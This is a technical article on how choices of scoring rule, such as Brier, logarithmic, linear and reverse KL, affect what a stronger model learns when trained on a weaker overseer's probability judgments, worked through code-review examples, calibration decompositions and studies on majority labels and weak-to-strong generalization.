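# Choosing Scoring Rules for Training Models on the Probability Judgments of Weaker Overseers

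## What is being scored when a weaker overseer trains a stronger model?

A scoring rule is a function that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists developed the first ones to check weather forecasts, and economists later adopted them to get people to report what they believe (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). In machine learning, these functions serve as training losses. A model states a probability, the function scores it, and training adjusts the model to lower the score.

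In the textbook case, the score depends on a known outcome, such as whether it rained. Developers of capable AI models often have no such outcome to score against, so they train on the judgment of a person or smaller model that knows less about the task than the model being trained. The scoring rule then affects what the model learns from its supervisor and which of the supervisor's errors it adopts.

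In code review, for example, a coding agent submits a patch, which is a change to a program that should fix a reported fault. A reviewer gives a 70% probability that the patch is correct. A stronger model trains on thousands of these judgments until it can give its own probabilities for new patches. The reviewer, human or AI, is the overseer, and the stronger model is the student. Many software teams already use AI reviewers, because agents write code faster than people can read it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per proposed change rose 91% in teams that rely heavily on AI.

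Let x be what the student sees (the fault report, the code and the patch) and y the true outcome, 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it is not. The overseer's stated probability is q, here 0.7, and the student's is p(x), or p for short. The true probability that y = 1 given x is η(x) ("eta"). Since any single patch is either correct or not, η(x) means the share of correct patches among all those that look the same to the student. If x determines whether the patch is correct, η(x) is 0 or 1.

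### Proper and improper rules

Scores are losses here, so lower is better; part of the literature treats them as rewards and reverses the signs. If a rule assigns the loss S(p, y) to the statement p, and the true probability is η, then the expected loss of stating p is

η·S(p, 1) + (1 − η)·S(p, 0).

A rule is proper if, for every η, no statement has a lower expected loss than p = η. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a higher one. It is improper if, for some η, a statement other than the truth does better. Four rules will come up repeatedly:

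- Brier, or quadratic: S(p, y) = (p − y)²
- Logarithmic: S(p, 1) = −log p and S(p, 0) = −log(1 − p)
- Spherical: S(p, 1) = −p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) and S(p, 0) = −(1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²)
- Linear: S(p, y) = |p − y|

The Brier rule dates from 1950, the logarithmic rule from 1952, and the spherical rule from psychology in the 1960s. In machine learning, the logarithmic rule is called cross-entropy and is the usual loss for training classifiers.

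The proof that the Brier rule is strictly proper takes two lines. The expected loss is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = p² − 2ηp + η
= (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term does not contain p, and the square is zero only at p = η. For the logarithmic rule, setting the derivative to zero gives η/p = (1 − η)/(1 − p), whose only solution is also p = η. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) goes through the details.

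The linear rule looks just as reasonable, since a reviewer who says 70% about a correct patch loses 0.3 and one who says 80% loses 0.2. But its expected loss is η(1 − p) + (1 − η)p = η − (2η − 1)p, a straight line in p. Whenever η is above 1/2 the line slopes downward all the way, and the best statement is p = 1. Below 1/2 it is p = 0. Cosma Shalizi sets this as an exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026). The expected losses for a patch whose true probability is 0.7 show the difference:

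| Stated p | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | −0.707 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 | −0.762 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 | −0.729 | 0.340 |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | infinite | −0.700 | 0.300 |

The first three columns reach their minimum at 0.7. The linear column keeps falling to the bottom.

Plain accuracy, which counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 1/2, is proper but not strictly proper. When η = 0.7, forecasts of 0.7, 0.9 and 1 all have the same expected loss of 0.3. A developer who picks models by accuracy alone therefore cannot tell an honest 70% from an unfounded 100%.

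A proper rule gives the reviewer a reason to be honest, and perhaps to take more care, but it doesn't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. If the reviewer believes that the probability is 0.7, then 0.7 replaces η in the reviewer's own calculation, and a strictly proper rule makes 0.7 the best thing to report, even if that belief is wrong.

### The cost of a wrong probability

The amount by which the expected loss of stating p exceeds the expected loss of stating the truth is the Bregman divergence of the rule, written d(p, η). For the Brier rule the proof above already contains it: d(p, η) = (p − η)². For the logarithmic rule it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

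d(p, η) = η log(η/p) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − p)).

When η = 0.7, stating either 0.5 or 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected loss by 0.04 under the Brier rule. Under the logarithmic rule, stating 0.5 raises it by 0.082 and stating 0.9 raises it by 0.154. Both rules are strictly proper, so 0.7 is the best statement under each, but they penalize other statements differently. The increase under the logarithmic rule is the KL divergence, which is not symmetric, so stating 0.7 when η = 0.9 raises the expected loss by 0.116 rather than 0.154.

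The standard account of why this works is Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a much-cited journal article in 2007. It gives a rigorous form of a result that goes back to John McCarthy and Leonard Savage. Let H(η) be the expected loss of stating the truth, which is η(1 − η) for the Brier rule and the Shannon entropy for the logarithmic one. Apart from some technical conditions, a rule for yes-no events is proper exactly when H is concave (it bends downward) and

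S(p, 1) = H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p), S(p, 0) = H(p) − pH′(p).

The formula can be pictured as the curve H and its tangent at p. The tangent's height at η is the expected loss of stating p when η is true, and the gap between tangent and curve there is the Bregman divergence. The gap is never negative because a concave curve never rises above its tangents. Where the curve has a straight stretch, the gap is zero for several statements at once, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Accuracy is such a rule, because its H consists of two straight lines that meet at 1/2. Any strictly concave curve yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many of them.

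### Calibration, sharpness and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability r happen in a fraction r of cases. For example, seven in ten of the patches that a calibrated reviewer rates at 70% are correct. Sharpness is how far the forecasts are from the base rate, the overall share of correct patches. Gneiting and Raftery point out that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. They hold that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

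A good Brier score requires more than calibration, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how much each ingredient contributes. Sort the judgments into groups by stated probability. Let group k hold a share w_k of the cases, with stated probability q_k and observed frequency o_k, and let ō be the base rate. Then

Brier score = Σ w_k(q_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

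The sum with q_k in it is the calibration term, which forecasters also call reliability; it is zero for a calibrated reviewer. The sum with o_k − ō is resolution, the degree to which the groups really differ, and it lowers the loss. The remaining term is uncertainty, which depends on the patches and not on the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer has judged 100 patches, of which 60 turned out to be correct:

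| Stated probability | Patches | Correct | Frequency | Calibration term | Resolution term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.027 |

Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240, so the Brier score is 0.015 − 0.027 + 0.240 = 0.228. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter way to get the same terms. Replacing the reviewer's numbers with the observed frequencies 0.75, 0.60 and 0.30 lowers the score to 0.213, and replacing them all with the base rate of 0.60 gives 0.240. The calibration term is the reviewer's potential improvement from recalibration, 0.228 − 0.213 = 0.015, and resolution is the recalibrated reviewer's improvement over the base rate, 0.240 − 0.213 = 0.027.

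The middle row shows why sharpness and resolution need separate names. When this reviewer says 70%, the forecast moves away from the base rate, but the patches in the group are correct exactly as often as any others. That is sharpness without resolution. (Usage varies. In the tradition that Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, follows, "sharpness" means the variance of outcomes that remains within the groups.)

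Expected calibration error (ECE), a popular summary of calibration, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size. The reviewer's ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. A forecaster who says 60% about every patch has an ECE of zero, yet doesn't distinguish between patches and has a worse Brier score than the miscalibrated reviewer. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that anyone can game the measure in this way. ECE also depends on the grouping. If all 100 patches are in a single group, the reviewer's ECE drops to 0.08 because the overstated and understated probabilities partly cancel. For both reasons, a low ECE is weak evidence of good forecasts unless a proper score accompanies it.

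Every strictly proper scoring rule has a split between calibration and resolution like the Brier rule's, as Jochen Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). The forecast specialists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. With enough past outcomes, a developer can learn that this reviewer's 70% means 60%, but relabelling the number won't show which 24 of those 40 patches are correct. A stronger student might be able to see that from the code, even though all 40 training labels are 0.7.

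### Three ways a judgment enters training

In the simplest arrangement, the developer uses the reviewer's probability q as the training target, called a soft label. The student's loss on a patch is then q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). This is the earlier expected loss with q in place of η, so under a strictly proper rule the minimum is at p = q. Whether the patch works affects the loss only through its influence on the reviewer.

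Often the reviewer gives only a pass or fail verdict, or the developer rounds 0.7 up to 1, and the developer treats this hard label as the outcome. The rule remains proper, but the student now learns the probability that the reviewer approves the patch, which can differ greatly from the probability that the patch is correct. Shen and colleagues had three AI models, each at three effort settings, review 90 patches that had all passed a benchmark's tests; stronger tests showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Pooled over the nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). If those rates held for every patch, one with a 60% chance of being correct would pass about 78% of the time, and a well-trained student would state 78%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes the same problem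 in evaluation, where raw verdicts from an AI judge give a systematically biased estimate of a model's performance.

Collecting many verdicts on the same item produces something that looks like a soft label. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) compares two ways of recording people's uncertainty about whether one sentence follows from another. One dataset has 100 categorical labels for each item, and the other has two or three stated probabilities, which preserve much of the information at far lower cost. In that task the spread of human opinion is a fair stand-in for the truth, since what a sentence implies depends on how people read it. The same isn't true of code, where seventy reviewers out of a hundred may pass a faulty patch because all seventy overlooked the same fault.

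Sometimes the outcome becomes known later. The reviewer says 70% today, and next week the patch fails a more thorough set of tests. The developer now has two candidate targets, the judgment q = 0.7 and the clean label y = 0, and can train on either or on a mixture. If the student also said 0.7, its Brier loss is 0.49 against the clean label, but the lowest possible against the soft label. The developer can also use the outcome to score the reviewer. Clean labels can still be wrong, though. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 test-based labels, they changed 11 of them, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original fault report may not require what the failing test checks. Their acceptance rates for wrong patches may therefore make the reviewers look worse than they are.

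### Two rules, two choices

In this arrangement, a scoring rule can be used for elicitation, which means paying or grading the reviewer so that the stated probabilities are honest, and separately for estimation, which means fitting the student to the data. Gneiting and Raftery treat both uses in the same theory, but a developer can choose a different rule for each. For example, a developer could pay reviewers by the Brier rule whenever test results come in, and train the student on their reports with the logarithmic rule.

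The distinction affects whether the developer can fix a bad choice of rule by retraining. Suppose the reviewer believes 0.7 but is paid by the linear rule. Reporting 1 then maximizes the expected payment, and a student trained on that report with a proper rule learns to say 1. Now suppose the reviewer is paid by the Brier rule and honestly reports 0.7, but the developer trains the student with the linear rule. The student again learns to say 1. The developer can fix only the second case by retraining, because the 0.7 is still in the data.

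A payment scheme influences a human reviewer's reports through incentives, but an AI reviewer has usually learned how to state probabilities during its own training. The rule that elicits its reports is therefore whatever scoring rule its developers used then, possibly years earlier and for another purpose.

### Why overseers err, and why the problem grows

An overseer's error consists of noise and bias. Noise averages out over repeated judgments of the same x. For example, the reviewer might say 0.6 when tired and 0.8 the next morning. Bias remains however many judgments the developer collects. A reviewer who does not know that a certain function fails on empty input will overrate every patch that relies on it.

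*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human judges. AI judges are also biased, but not all in the same direction. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models more than 1,400 short programs, half of them correct, and asked whether each met its description. The models frequently rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested mostly made the opposite error, accepting incorrect code. Those reviewers could run the code, and many of the patches they were given were incorrect but had already passed a test suite, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A correction that suits one reviewer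 could easily make another less accurate.

Better judges give more consistent verdicts, but the improvement is limited. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest of eight AI judges changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the strongest ones still changed 12 to 15%. Taking a majority vote among judges helped little because their errors were not independent.

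The difficulty increases as the student becomes more capable than the overseer. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by having a small model label a larger model's training data, a setup that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adopts from Burns and colleagues (2023). Human inspectors also disproportionately miss rare faults, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking can become more expensive as AI output improves, because few errors remain.

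This problem gets worse as the coding agent improves, even if the reviewer's attention never slips. Shen and colleagues found that stronger tests reject about one in six of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests on Django, the web framework in their study. At that rate, and with the pooled error rates above, about half of the reviewer's "fail" labels would be right. If the agent improved until only one patch in fifty was wrong, and the reviewer stayed the same, only about 9% of those labels would be right, and most of the student's examples of bad code would be good code that the reviewer had misjudged.

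## What does the student learn from the overseer's probabilities, and which errors does it inherit?

A student that trains on a reviewer's probabilities learns to predict the reviewer. Many patches look the same to the student, and the reviewer's probability can vary among them. With unlimited data, and enough capacity to represent any function of x, the student ends up stating the average of those probabilities,

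m(x) = E[q | x],

where E[· | x] means the average over all cases with the same x. Every strictly proper rule leads to this answer, so the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules all have the same target when the labels are soft.

The proof is short. The loss on one judgment is, as before, q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). The student has to state a single p for all cases with the same x, and neither S(p, 1) nor S(p, 0) depends on q. Averaging the loss over the reviewer's judgments therefore just replaces q with its average:

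m(x)·S(p, 1) + (1 − m(x))·S(p, 0).

This is the expected loss from assigning probability p to an event whose probability is m(x). Under a strictly proper rule, it is lowest only at p = m(x).

This result is a special case of a general theorem about prediction. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (Banerjee, Guo and Wang, 2005) proved that the conditional average is the best prediction of a random quantity under every Bregman loss and, under mild conditions, under no other loss. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) connects this to scoring rules. The extra loss under a proper rule is a Bregman divergence, and the mean minimizes the average divergence whichever curve H generates the rule. However, a student with limited capacity can only approximate m(x), and different proper rules can then favor different approximations.

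### Noise averages out and bias stays

Under the Brier rule, the average cost of the overseer's errors splits into two parts:

E[(q − η(x))² | x] = Var(q | x) + (m(x) − η(x))².

The variance is noise, and the other term is the squared bias. A student that states m(x) incurs only the squared bias. For example, suppose a kind of patch is correct 60% of the time, and the reviewer says 0.6 when tired and 0.8 the next morning, equally often. The reviewer's average extra loss is (0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.02. The student says the average, 0.7, and has an extra loss of 0.01. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, use a version of this split that holds for any Bregman divergence.

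Which of the reviewer's errors count as noise depends on the student's inputs. Suppose the reviewer is more generous on Friday afternoons. If the training data don't show when each review took place, the student averages over the week, and only the reviewer's average generosity remains as bias. If x includes a time stamp, the student learns to give higher probabilities to patches reviewed on Friday afternoons. A more capable student can inherit more of these errors because it is better at finding features that predict them. If the reviewer overrates long patches with tidy comments, a student that can detect those features will learn to overrate the same patches.

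An AI overseer may produce no noise at all in this sense. If it always gives the same probability for the same input, and the student sees that input, then Var(q | x) is zero and the student's target contains every quirk of that model. Xu and colleagues therefore define the average differently, treating the overseer as a random draw from the models that other training data or random choices could have produced. They find that a student is more likely to outperform its overseer if it comes close to an average over such models. Their analysis suggests using an ensemble of overseers to approximate that average. Labels from one fixed overseer don't show which of its judgments the other models would share.

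The student inherits the overseer's bias in full. Suppose an overseer sees the right evidence but overstates it by doubling the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). When the true probability is 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3. Doubling the log-odds squares the odds to 49 to 9, so the overseer reports 49/58, about 0.845. Similarly, 0.6 becomes 0.69 and 0.9 becomes 0.99. The student learns to report these same numbers, and more data brings it closer to them. At a true probability of 0.7, the extra loss from reporting 0.845 instead of 0.7 is 0.021 under the Brier rule and 0.066 under the logarithmic rule.

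This student would still be right as often as a calibrated one, since doubling the log-odds never moves a probability across 1/2. With more than two possible answers, a student can choose correctly despite even larger errors in the overseer's probabilities. In *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2023) deliberately built overseers with less than 30% accuracy and used them to train students that reached 90% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their theory requires the correct class to be among the overseer's top few often enough, and no wrong class to appear there too often. A yes-no question has only one wrong answer, so an overseer who is wrong 70% of the time about every kind of patch teaches the student that answer. Even in the ten-class experiment, the students' accuracy doesn't show that their probabilities were good.

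### What other training targets teach

The developer could replace each soft label q with a random yes-no label that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The average of these labels for a given x is still m(x), so a student trained with a strictly proper rule has the same target. The student needs more data to reach that target, because each draw adds variance of q(1 − q). If the reviewer always says 0.7 about some kind of patch, a single soft label gives that number exactly, while the average of 100 random labels is typically off by about 0.046.

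Most other changes to the labels or the loss change the target itself. Suppose the reviewer's report on a certain kind of patch is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.95. A student with unlimited data would then learn the following:

| Training target and loss | What the student learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, any strictly proper rule | Average report | 0.65 |
| Labels drawn at random with probability q | Average report | 0.65 |
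| Absolute distance between p and q | Median report | 0.60 |
| Each report rounded to 0 or 1, strictly proper rule | Chance that a report is above 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Majority of three independent rounded reports, strictly proper rule | Chance that at least two are above 1/2 | 0.74 |
| Reverse KL divergence | Average report in log-odds | 0.73 |
| Soft labels, linear rule | 1 if the average report is above 1/2 | 1.00 |

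Absolute error appears in the third and last rows of the table, with very different results. In the third row, the developer uses q as the target and penalizes the distance |q − p|, which is smallest on average when p is the median of q. In the last row, the developer applies the linear rule to each possible outcome and weights the two losses by q and 1 − q, which pushes the student's p to 0 or 1. With the Brier rule, both procedures train the same student, because the weighted loss, q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the second term doesn't depend on p.

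### Majority votes

Many datasets contain only the majority verdict of several annotators. A student that fits those verdicts with a proper scoring rule learns how likely a majority is to approve, and this probability moves toward 0 or 1 as the panel grows. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of approving a certain kind of patch. A majority approves it 78% of the time on a panel of three, 84% on a panel of five, and 92% on a panel of eleven.

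*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) uses a stylized model to work out how quickly overconfidence grows when a student trains on majority labels. The labelers all use the same underlying linear score for each item, and each label is an independent random draw whose probability depends on that score. Logistic regression on all the individual labels recovers the score with the correct scale. Logistic regression on the majority labels recovers the correct direction, so it still learns which items are more likely to be positive, but it inflates the scale roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of labelers. Because the score is the log-odds, this inflation makes the student more overconfident with each added labeler.

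The same analysis also gives a reason to use majority votes. If the labelers differ in reliability, or the student's loss assumes the wrong pattern of labeler errors, adding labelers eventually stops improving the estimate from all the labels but keeps slowly improving the estimate from majority votes. A developer who needs only a pass or fail decision may reasonably prefer votes. But this argument assumes that labelers are right more often than not. If eleven AI reviewers independently accepted wrong patches at the 59% rate that Shen and colleagues found, their majority would accept 73% of them.

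*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) examined the effect of majority labels when a developer recalibrates a model after training. The usual tool is temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a single number (the temperature) chosen to fit held-out labels. A higher temperature makes the model less confident. In a toy dataset with three clusters, annotators agreed completely about two clusters and split 70 to 30 on the middle one, so the majority label there was always the same. Temperature scaling on majority labels raised the calibration error against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%, but a developer who checked only against majority labels would have seen the error fall from 3.25% to 1.11%.

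The study then used four real image and text datasets, with two models for each. The table gives the expected calibration error against individual annotators' labels, in percent, for one of the two models:

| Dataset | Before scaling | Scaled to majority labels | Scaled to all labels | Scaled to one random label per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 4.97 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
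| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 27.79 | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 25.87 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 34.56 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 |

Unlike in the toy example, temperature scaling to majority labels reduced error in all eight settings, but it left much more error than scaling to the annotators' actual labels. A more flexible method fitted to the same majority labels didn't close the gap and did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight settings, as one would expect if the majority labels are the problem.

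The last column shows that random labels have the same target as soft ones. One label from a randomly chosen annotator did about as well as the full distribution in every setting, with differences below 0.6 percentage points. That makes annotation much cheaper, but the task was easy for noisy labels because temperature scaling fits only one number, which on CIFAR-10H was fitted on 5,000 images. A student learning a separate probability for each kind of patch would need far more random labels. The annotators for the two skin datasets were also simulated, with error rates that depended only on the diagnosis and not on how hard an image was, so the size of the errors on those datasets is less informative than the ranking of the methods.

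*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that rates the severity of cyberbullying. Trained on majority labels, the model had a Brier error of 0.294 against the distribution of five annotators' labels. Some of that error couldn't be removed, because five labels are only a sample of what annotators think. Temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the error to 0.182, which was about half of the possible reduction, and a richer correction fitted to the same labels lowered it to 0.164. A small correction fitted to the annotators' label distributions achieved most of the remaining reduction without retraining.

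Both studies measure success by agreement with the annotators, and Tao and colleagues call a randomly drawn annotator's label the "true label". But opinion is a poor substitute for the truth about skin lesions, as it is for code. If 30% of doctors call a lesion malignant, that does not mean it has a 30% chance of being cancer. Keeping the individual labels gives the developer an accurate m(x), but m(x) still includes the annotators' shared bias.

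### Reversing the divergence

Training with the logarithmic rule on soft labels minimizes KL(q‖p), the extra loss from stating p when q is true, apart from a term that the student can't influence. Researchers call this the forward KL divergence. The reverse KL divergence swaps the roles:

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Averaging this over the overseer's reports and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

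log(p/(1 − p)) = E[log(q/(1 − q)) | x].

Under reverse KL, the student learns the average of the overseer's log-odds. Suppose the overseer assigns 0.5 to half of the patches that look alike and 0.99 to the other half. Under forward KL the student learns 0.745. In log-odds the two reports are 0 and about 4.6, with an average of 2.3, so under reverse KL the student learns about 0.91. If the overseer always gives the same probability q for a given x, the two divergences have the same minimum, and a flexible student copies q.

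Log-odds grow without limit in magnitude near 0 and 1, so confident reports count for more under reverse KL. Changing 0.99 to 0.9999 in the example moves the student's answer only to 0.75 under forward KL, but to 0.99 under reverse KL. A single report of exactly 1 would fix the student's answer at 1 under reverse KL, unless another report was exactly 0. Whether this extra weight helps depends on why the overseer is confident. If the reviewer says 0.99 after running the code and 0.5 when they had no time to look, the confident reports deserve more weight. If the reviewer says 0.99 after missing a fault, reverse KL gives that mistake more influence.

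*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for reverse KL when there are many classes. A weak overseer's small probabilities for unlikely answers are often unreliable, and forward KL forces the student to give some weight to every answer that the overseer does. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answers about which the overseer is confident, and the paper's experiments mostly favored it. The paper also proves that if the functions the student can learn form a convex set (any mixture of two of them is also in the set) and include the truth, then training with reverse KL brings the student closer to the truth than the overseer is, by at least KL(student‖overseer). However, a student flexible enough to copy the overseer exactly would do so, which would make this divergence zero, and the theorem would guarantee only that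 the student is no worse than the overseer.

Reverse cross-entropy behaves quite differently from reverse KL. In the forward direction, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by the overseer's entropy, which is constant during training, so the two are interchangeable. In the reverse direction, they differ by the student's own entropy, which training can change. Reverse cross-entropy, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), is linear in the student's probability p. Like the linear rule, it drives a flexible student to 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the overseer's average log-odds. Xu and colleagues find that it is less sensitive than ordinary cross-entropy to the overseer's uncertainty, but pushing the student to 0 or 1 is a serious drawback for a developer who wants probabilities.

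The two ways of averaging also appear in work on combining expert forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches each proper rule with its own way of combining forecasts, called quasi-arithmetic pooling. This method transforms each forecast by the slope of the rule's expected-reward curve, averages the results and transforms back. For the Brier rule, the slope is a linear function of the forecast, so the method gives the ordinary average, or linear pool. For the logarithmic rule, it gives the log-odds average, or logarithmic pool. In the paper's example, three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%.

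Training a student on experts' forecasts with the logarithmic rule teaches it their ordinary average, not their logarithmic pool. Let d(a, b) be the extra loss from forecasting a when b is true. Training chooses the student's forecast p to minimize the average of d(p, q) over the experts' forecasts q, and for every strictly proper rule the minimum is at the ordinary average. Neyman and Roughgarden show that a rule's pool minimizes the average of d(q, p) instead. For the Brier rule, d is symmetric, so the two averages are the same. For the logarithmic rule, the developer gets the logarithmic pool only by training on d(q, p).

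Their main argument for the matching pool is that an aggregator who reports it is certain to beat the experts' average score, and by the same amount whatever happens. Suppose the experts report 0.5 and 0.99 and are scored with the logarithmic rule. An aggregator who reports the logarithmic pool, 0.91, gains about 0.256 over their average score whether the patch is correct or wrong. One who reports the linear pool, 0.745, gains 1.28 if the patch is wrong but only 0.06 if it is correct. This guarantee is a reason for cautious forecasters to like the logarithmic pool, and Neyman's later thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), notes that it often outperforms the more common linear pool in practice. The logarithmic pool can still differ from the true probability. If two experts have independent evidence, each worth 80%, both pools give 80%, but the true probability is higher.

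### When the overseer and the student see different things

A student can become miscalibrated even when the overseer is perfectly calibrated and reports honestly. Suppose half of all patches are correct. The reviewer runs the program and gets a signal, A, that is right 80% of the time. The student only reads the code and gets a signal, B, that is also right 80% of the time. The two signals are independent given whether the patch is correct. The reviewer reports 0.8 when A is positive and 0.2 when it is negative, which are the correct probabilities given A.

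When B is positive, the patch has an 80% chance of being correct. But the chance that the reviewer's signal is also positive is only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The average report is therefore

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608.

The student learns to output 0.61 when the true probability is 0.8 and, by symmetry, 0.39 when it is 0.2. It is still right 80% of the time, but it has an expected calibration error of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.197. Training on true outcomes would have given it a Brier score of 0.160, the same as the reviewer's.

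The outcome changes completely if one party sees everything that the other sees:

| Overseer sees | Student sees | Signals in this case | Student states | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B positive | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| A and B | B | B positive | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | A and B | Both positive | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| A | A and B | A positive, B negative | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the reviewer reports 0.94 when both signals are positive and 0.5 when they conflict. The student can't tell these cases apart, so it learns their average, which equals the true probability given B. In general, if the overseer sees everything in x and reports the correct probability given all of its evidence, then m(x) = η(x). The student is then as good as if it had trained on unlimited true outcomes.

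In the last two rows, the reviewer sees strictly less than the student. The student has the information to distinguish a 94% case from a 50% case, but it learns to predict 0.8 for both because the reviewer labels both 0.8. It stays calibrated, since 80% of these patches are correct overall, but it is no sharper than the reviewer. Likewise, a student trained on the earlier reviewer's 40 labels of 0.7 would predict 0.7 for all 40 patches, even if it could tell which were correct.

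Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the student learns η(x). A calibrated overseer's errors, y − q, average to zero among all cases with the same q, but the student learns η(x) only if they average to zero among all cases with the same x. The first row fails this condition because the reviewer is too pessimistic by 0.19 on average when B is positive.

The example generalizes to overseers of any strength. Keep the base rate at 1/2, let the overseer's signal be right with probability a, and let it be independent of x given the outcome. Then

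m(x) − 1/2 = (2a − 1)²(η(x) − 1/2).

The student becomes more underconfident as the overseer gets weaker. Its distance from 1/2 shrinks to 64% of what it should be with a = 0.9, to 36% with a = 0.8, and to 4% with a = 0.6. In the last case, a student that knew the answer for certain would report 0.48 or 0.52. Overconfidence in the overseer offsets only part of this. If the 80% reviewer always rounded to 0 or 1, the student would report 0.68 when B is positive, still well below 0.8. The effect is smaller when the student and overseer share much of their evidence, as they usually do in practice, for example when both read the same patch.

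### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that a weighted average of differing, calibrated probability forecasts is itself uncalibrated and not sharp enough. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, explains that the average loses sharpness and can become underconfident as the forecasts diverge. The same problem can arise when a developer has several reviewers rate each patch and trains on the average of their probabilities. If two reviewers have independent 80% signals and both say 0.8, the soft label is 0.8, but the patch has a 94% chance of being correct.

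*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the exact size of the underconfidence for a family of rules that includes the Brier score. A forecast p implies an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p). If the individual forecasts are calibrated, the loss that their average implies exceeds its actual loss by twice the expected variance among the forecasts. The two reviewers disagree on 32% of patches, where one gives 0.8 and the other 0.2, a variance of 0.09. The expected variance across all patches is therefore 0.029. The average forecast implies a loss of 0.189, and its actual loss is 0.131. The difference is 0.058, twice the expected variance. Disagreement makes the average look less certain, but it also makes the average more accurate than the typical individual forecast.

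The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the average away from the base rate, for example by multiplying its log-odds by a factor above 1. A factor of 2 corrects the two reviewers' average exactly, turning 0.8 into 0.94 and leaving 0.5 unchanged. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe a more flexible method, the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, and the forecaster fits the distribution's two parameters to past outcomes. Setting both parameters to 1 leaves the average unchanged, while equal values above 1 push it away from 1/2. The same transformation can recalibrate a single forecaster, so a developer could also apply it to a student. The student that outputs 0.61 instead of 0.8 needs a log-odds factor of about 3.2.

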